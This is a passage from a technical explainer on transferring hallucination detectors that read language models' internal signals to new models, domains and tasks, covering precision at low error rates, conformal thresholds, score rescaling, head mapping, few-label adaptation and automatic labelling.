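3. Refit a head mapping. This corrects for a mismatch between two reading models' internals. It needs text that both models have processed, but no labels.
4. Adapt the detector with a few target labels. This can improve a ranking that has partly failed.
5. Retrain on a full set of target labels. This replaces the old dataset's cues, though the new dataset has cues of its own.

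### When errors become rarer

Take a detector that catches 80% of unfaithful spans and wrongly flags 10% of faithful ones. If a share p of all spans is unfaithful, the share of alarms that are right is

precision = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.1(1 − p))

If half of 1,000 spans are unfaithful, the detector correctly flags 400 and wrongly flags 50, so 89% of its flags are correct. If 5% of them are unfaithful, it correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags 95, so only 30% of its flags are correct.

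A rate of 5% is realistic. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) counts 943 responses with an unfaithful span among the 2,700 in RAGTruth's test set, but only 4.16% of the tokens are unfaithful. The rate also depends on which model wrote the responses. For the same test set, Rathmayr and colleagues report 9.3% for GPT-4's responses and 55.8% for Mistral-7B's.

Their best probe had an F1 of 76% across all six models' responses at the default threshold of 0.5, but only about 40% on those of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Part of this drop occurs because F1 falls when unfaithful text is rarer. The example detector's F1 would fall from 81% to 59% if the rate of unfaithful text fell from 35% to 10%. The probe also ranks these two models' responses less well, with an AUROC of 81 to 82%, compared with 84 to 92% for the other four. A new threshold could therefore recover only some of the loss.

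### When the scores shift

Suppose the example detector's scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for faithful spans and 2.12 for unfaithful ones. A threshold of 1.28 then flags 80% of unfaithful spans and 10% of faithful ones. The table shows what happens if moving the detector raises or lowers every score by 1 and the threshold stays the same.

| Change in scores | AUROC | Unfaithful spans caught | Faithful spans flagged | Alarms right, half unfaithful | Alarms right, 5% unfaithful |
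|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 80% | 10% | 89% | 30% |
| Up by 1 | 93% | 97% | 39% | 71% | 12% |
| Down by 1 | 93% | 44% | 1% | 97% | 67% |

Moving the threshold by the same amount as the scores repairs the damage completely, but the developer first has to know how far the scores moved. The change in the average score is not a reliable measure of this, because the average also depends on the share of unfaithful spans. If that share fell from 50% to 5% and nothing else changed, the average would fall by 0.95, almost the same as if every score had shifted down by 1. Lowering the threshold to match would make the detector flag far too many faithful spans.

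A safer method that also needs no labels is to limit how often the detector flags text. A developer can run it on a large sample of target text and choose the threshold that flags 5% of the spans. If at least 90% of the spans are faithful, the detector flags at most 5/90, or 5.6%, of the faithful ones, even if every flag is wrong. This doesn't show how many unfaithful spans it catches.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

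*Conformal* methods use labelled examples to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee. To limit false alarms to 5%, a simple version works as follows:

1. Collect n faithful spans from the target and score them.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the score at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. Flag a new span only if it scores higher.

With 199 faithful spans, the threshold is the 190th lowest score. A new faithful span is equally likely to fall into any of the 200 gaps around the sorted scores, and 10 of those gaps lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. The method needs at least 19 faithful spans for a 5% limit and 99 for a 1% limit. The 5% is an average over possible samples, and for any one sample of 199, the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%.

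*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) applies the same idea to several detection scores at once, using a calibration set of prompts that don't lead to hallucinations. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) instead calibrates a text-based detector on hallucinated examples, using 595 to 629 per dataset. Its threshold is set to catch a chosen share of errors and doesn't limit false alarms. This approach also requires more labelling when errors are rare. If 5% of spans are unfaithful, finding 600 of them means labelling about 12,000 spans, while finding 199 faithful ones means labelling about 210.

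The conformal guarantee depends on the calibration examples resembling the target, because otherwise a new span's score is not equally likely to fall into each gap between the calibration scores. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that guarantees can fail when either the inputs or the mix of labels changes, and recommends a new calibration set for each domain. A false-alarm limit set only on faithful spans is less fragile because it still holds when the share of unfaithful spans changes, as long as faithful text gets the same scores, although precision will change.

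Tests on other kinds of detector show how far error rates can exceed their limits after a move. *ConformalGuard* (2026) set a 1% false-alarm limit for a spam classifier using legitimate emails from one collection. The false-alarm rate was 2.1% on legitimate emails from another. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) set a 5% limit on errors in approved partial solutions to mathematical problems. The error rate was 14.8% when the method moved from an arithmetic dataset to GSM8K, a set of word problems, but 5.1% in the reverse direction, so one successful move is weak evidence that another will succeed.

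The closest test on internal signals concerns jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a model to produce harmful content. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate using 200 curated prompts from the Dolly dataset, but the rate rose above 5% on prompts from real users. The thresholds were too low because the Dolly prompts had lower scores than real users' prompts. For one detector, calibrating on equally small samples of real users' prompts produced fewer false alarms, so the small sample wasn't the main problem.

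*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes a method that reduces the risk without removing it. The method uses a classifier that recognizes domains to adjust for an unknown mix of familiar ones. In the paper's hallucination-detection test, both this method and standard calibration came close to the target detection rate on average, but the adaptive method's rate varied less. The method could help if a service went from handling mostly summaries to mostly questions, but only if the calibration data included both.

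*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) applies a procedure called Learn-then-Test to the internal signals of robot-control models. The procedure searches for a threshold that meets both a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum detection rate, and returns no threshold if the data don't support both targets. On unfamiliar tasks, the targets held in far more runs than with two other conformal methods. The two limits also give a lower bound on precision. For example, if 5% of cases are errors, and the detector catches at least 80% of them and wrongly flags at most 10% of the other cases, then at least about 30% of its alarms are right.

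### Rescaling the scores

A threshold is enough for a yes-or-no decision. A developer who wants to treat a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance of an error has to rescale the scores. A common method fits two numbers, a and b, on labelled target examples and computes

new score = σ(a × old score + b)

If a is positive, rescaling leaves the ranking of spans unchanged, so AUROC stays the same. This is true of any rescaling in which a higher old score always gives a higher new score.

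Rescaling can, however, change the AUROC when different groups are rescaled differently. For example, raising every data-to-text score relative to the summary scores leaves the ranking within each task unchanged but can change the AUROC for the pooled tasks. If the pooled AUROC then rises, this may only mean that the rescaling has captured which task has more errors.

A detector can rank outputs well and still give inaccurate probabilities. *HalluScan* (2026) tested six detection methods, measuring ranking by AUROC and the accuracy of the probabilities by *expected calibration error*, the average gap between a score and the actual rate of errors at that score. The method with the smallest gap, 0.08 after a correction to its scores, came fourth by AUROC, and the method that came second had a gap of 0.37.

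If only the error rate has changed, rescaling the scores requires just an estimate of the new rate. Rathmayr and colleagues weighted faithful and unfaithful responses equally in training, so a score of 0.5 means roughly a 50% chance that a response is unfaithful when half of all responses are. When 10% are unfaithful, the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:9, and the same score means about a 10% chance. A response then needs a score above 0.9 to be more likely unfaithful than not. This correction assumes that the distribution of scores hasn't changed among either faithful or unfaithful responses.

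### Refitting for a new reading model

When the reading model changes, the old classifier's inputs must be matched to the new model's heads or coordinates, which rescaling the final score can't do. Chuang and colleagues matched them with a regression that predicts the old model's lookback ratios from the new model's. A fitted map also tends to reduce the spread of the scores, because least-squares predictions vary less than the values they were fitted to. If the mapped signals explain 64% of the variance in the old detector's score, the mapped scores have 80% of the original standard deviation, and fewer of them will pass a high threshold. The threshold therefore needs to be reset after mapping.

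A developer who still has the labelled training text can more simply run the same responses through the new model and train a new classifier on its signals. The labels remain valid because they describe the text, not the model reading it. Rathmayr and colleagues estimate that extracting hidden states for a new reading model takes under an hour on one A100 GPU, plus a search for the best layer if the architecture is unfamiliar. CH-Wang and colleagues used this approach successfully with Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B. A map is therefore most useful when a detector has been released without its training data. Neither mapping nor retraining supplies examples of the new model's own mistakes.

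### What a few target labels add

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested how quickly LEMON can adapt to a held-out model. They added a second output layer for each training model that kept the heads separate instead of averaging them. They then froze the network, used it to compute one number per head for the held-out model, and fitted a logistic classifier to these numbers using a few labelled responses. For comparison, they trained a lookback-ratio classifier only on those responses.

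With 10 labelled responses for a task, LEMON's AUROC was 2.2 points higher than the lookback classifier's, averaged over all 18 combinations of model and task. With more, the lookback classifier, a simple classifier trained from scratch, did about as well. Training on five other models therefore helps most when the developer has almost no labels. LEMON's main advantage in that case is that it can run without any, and the second output layer didn't noticeably weaken this ability when the two layers had equal weight in training.

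Ten labelled responses may also include no unfaithful ones to learn from. If 9.3% of responses are unfaithful, as with GPT-4 on RAGTruth, ten random ones will all be faithful about 38% of the time, so adapting a detector with few labels is harder when the generating model is better.

*Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) reports more points on such a curve for a detector of false statements about pictures. The detector uses attention heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that processes images and text.

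| Labelled tokens of each kind | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 50 | 93.6% |
| 100 | 94.3% |
| 500 | Within 1.3 points of full training |
| 2,000 | No measurable difference from full training |

The curve shows how well a few labels work when they come from the same dataset as the test. Detecting unfaithful text would probably take more labels, because unfaithful tokens tend to come in runs. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* estimates that in RAGTruth, the token after an unfaithful one has a 91% chance of also being unfaithful. This implies an average run of about 11 tokens, so fifty unfaithful tokens might come from only five separate mistakes.

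A few labels can fix a detector that ranks answers in reverse after a move. In Vaddi and Vaddi, a classifier scored 21% after a move between domains, and reversing its output would raise that to 79%. Ten correct and ten incorrect answers would usually be enough to notice such a reversal. They wouldn't be enough to tell a detector at 45% from one at 55%, and reversing the one at 55% would make it worse.

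### Retraining and automatic labels

*Mycelium* (2026), a study of how researchers evaluate these detectors, reports that more supervision often makes a detector more accurate on familiar data but less portable across models, domains and labelling rules. A detector can lose accuracy on new data even when the reading model stays the same. When Rathmayr and colleagues moved their RAGTruth probes to HaluEval's summaries, AUROC fell by 10 to 17 points, to 64–70%, and only new training data can repair such a loss.

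The new labels should match the intended use. Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes on short answers without documents. These probes did worse than probes trained on RAGTruth, even though they had 7 to 28 times as many examples as RAGTruth's 15,090. The gap was still 8 to 21 points when neither set of probes had its inputs compressed, though other differences remained.

Few developers can pay people to label 15,000 responses. Chuang and colleagues had GPT-4o label 3,655 responses instead. Evaluators checked 70 of its verdicts on summaries and rejected two, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could be as high as about 10%.

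Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, automated the work on a larger scale. They describe a set of 15,000 answers by Llama-2-7B to questions from SQuAD v2, although the two parts they list, of 10,500 and 5,000, add up to 15,500. SQuAD v2 includes questions that the passage can't answer. Each response has two automatic labels and no human one. The first comes from these rules:

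1. If a reference answer appears in the response, label the response faithful.
2. Otherwise, compare the meaning of the response with the reference answers, and label it faithful if the similarity is at least 0.72.
3. If the question has no answer, label the response faithful only if it contains a phrase such as "not enough information".

The second label is the verdict of Mistral-7B, which reads the passage, question and response. The researchers train their probes mainly on this one.

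Each rule can pass an unfaithful response. The first can pass a response that contains the right answer but adds an invented detail. If it matches characters, as described, a reference answer of "10" also matches "1066". The second can pass a wrong year if it is close enough in meaning to the right one. The third can pass a response that includes "not enough information" followed by a guess. The two labels disagree most on borderline cases, such as paraphrases and partly supported answers, so dropping the disagreements would leave an easier dataset. The automatic labels also cover the test set, so a high score there may partly reflect Mistral-7B's mistakes.

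A judge's errors do more damage when unfaithful text is rare. Suppose that 5% of spans are unfaithful and a judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the faithful ones. Out of 1,000 spans, the judge flags 45 correctly and about 48 wrongly, so more than half of its "unfaithful" labels are wrong.

Such a judge also distorts the detector's threshold. If it tends to flag supported claims that look suspicious, the spans it labels faithful will have unusually low scores. A threshold set on them will be too low, and the detector will raise more false alarms than planned. If the judge misses real errors, some unfaithful spans with high scores end up in the calibration set and push the threshold up.

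The software that processes the judge's output can also add errors. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B to label spans for half of the models. It sometimes listed a span as unsupported and then retracted this in its explanation, but the program read only the list. They estimate that this affected 1.7% of the flagged spans, far fewer than the judge's own false alarms. A modest human check on the target can reveal both problems if it includes spans the judge accepted as well as those it flagged.

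### What each kind of move requires

For every row of this table, the developer should set the threshold on text from the target model, task or domain, because no study of unfaithful text shows that an old threshold reliably works after the detector is moved.

| Move | Data needed | What to refit | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New domain, same models | About 200 faithful spans for the threshold; matched labels if the ranking has fallen | The threshold, and often the classifier | Strong that rankings can fail; weak on how many labels restore them |
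| New size, same family | The old labelled text, or unlabelled text that both models have read | The classifier or the head mapping, then the threshold | Moderate for maps on given spans, from one pair of models (Chuang and colleagues); weak on short windows |
| New family | No labels for LEMON; more than ten labelled responses per task for a new lookback classifier | The threshold for LEMON; otherwise the classifier and the threshold | Moderate for ranking, from six models, half with automatic labels (Bar-Shalom and colleagues); no test of a threshold fixed in advance |
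| New generating model, fixed reader | Unlabelled responses to limit alarms; a small labelled sample to estimate the error rate | The threshold | Strongest for ranking, with a loss of about 2 points (Rathmayr and colleagues), but only on models from 2023 |
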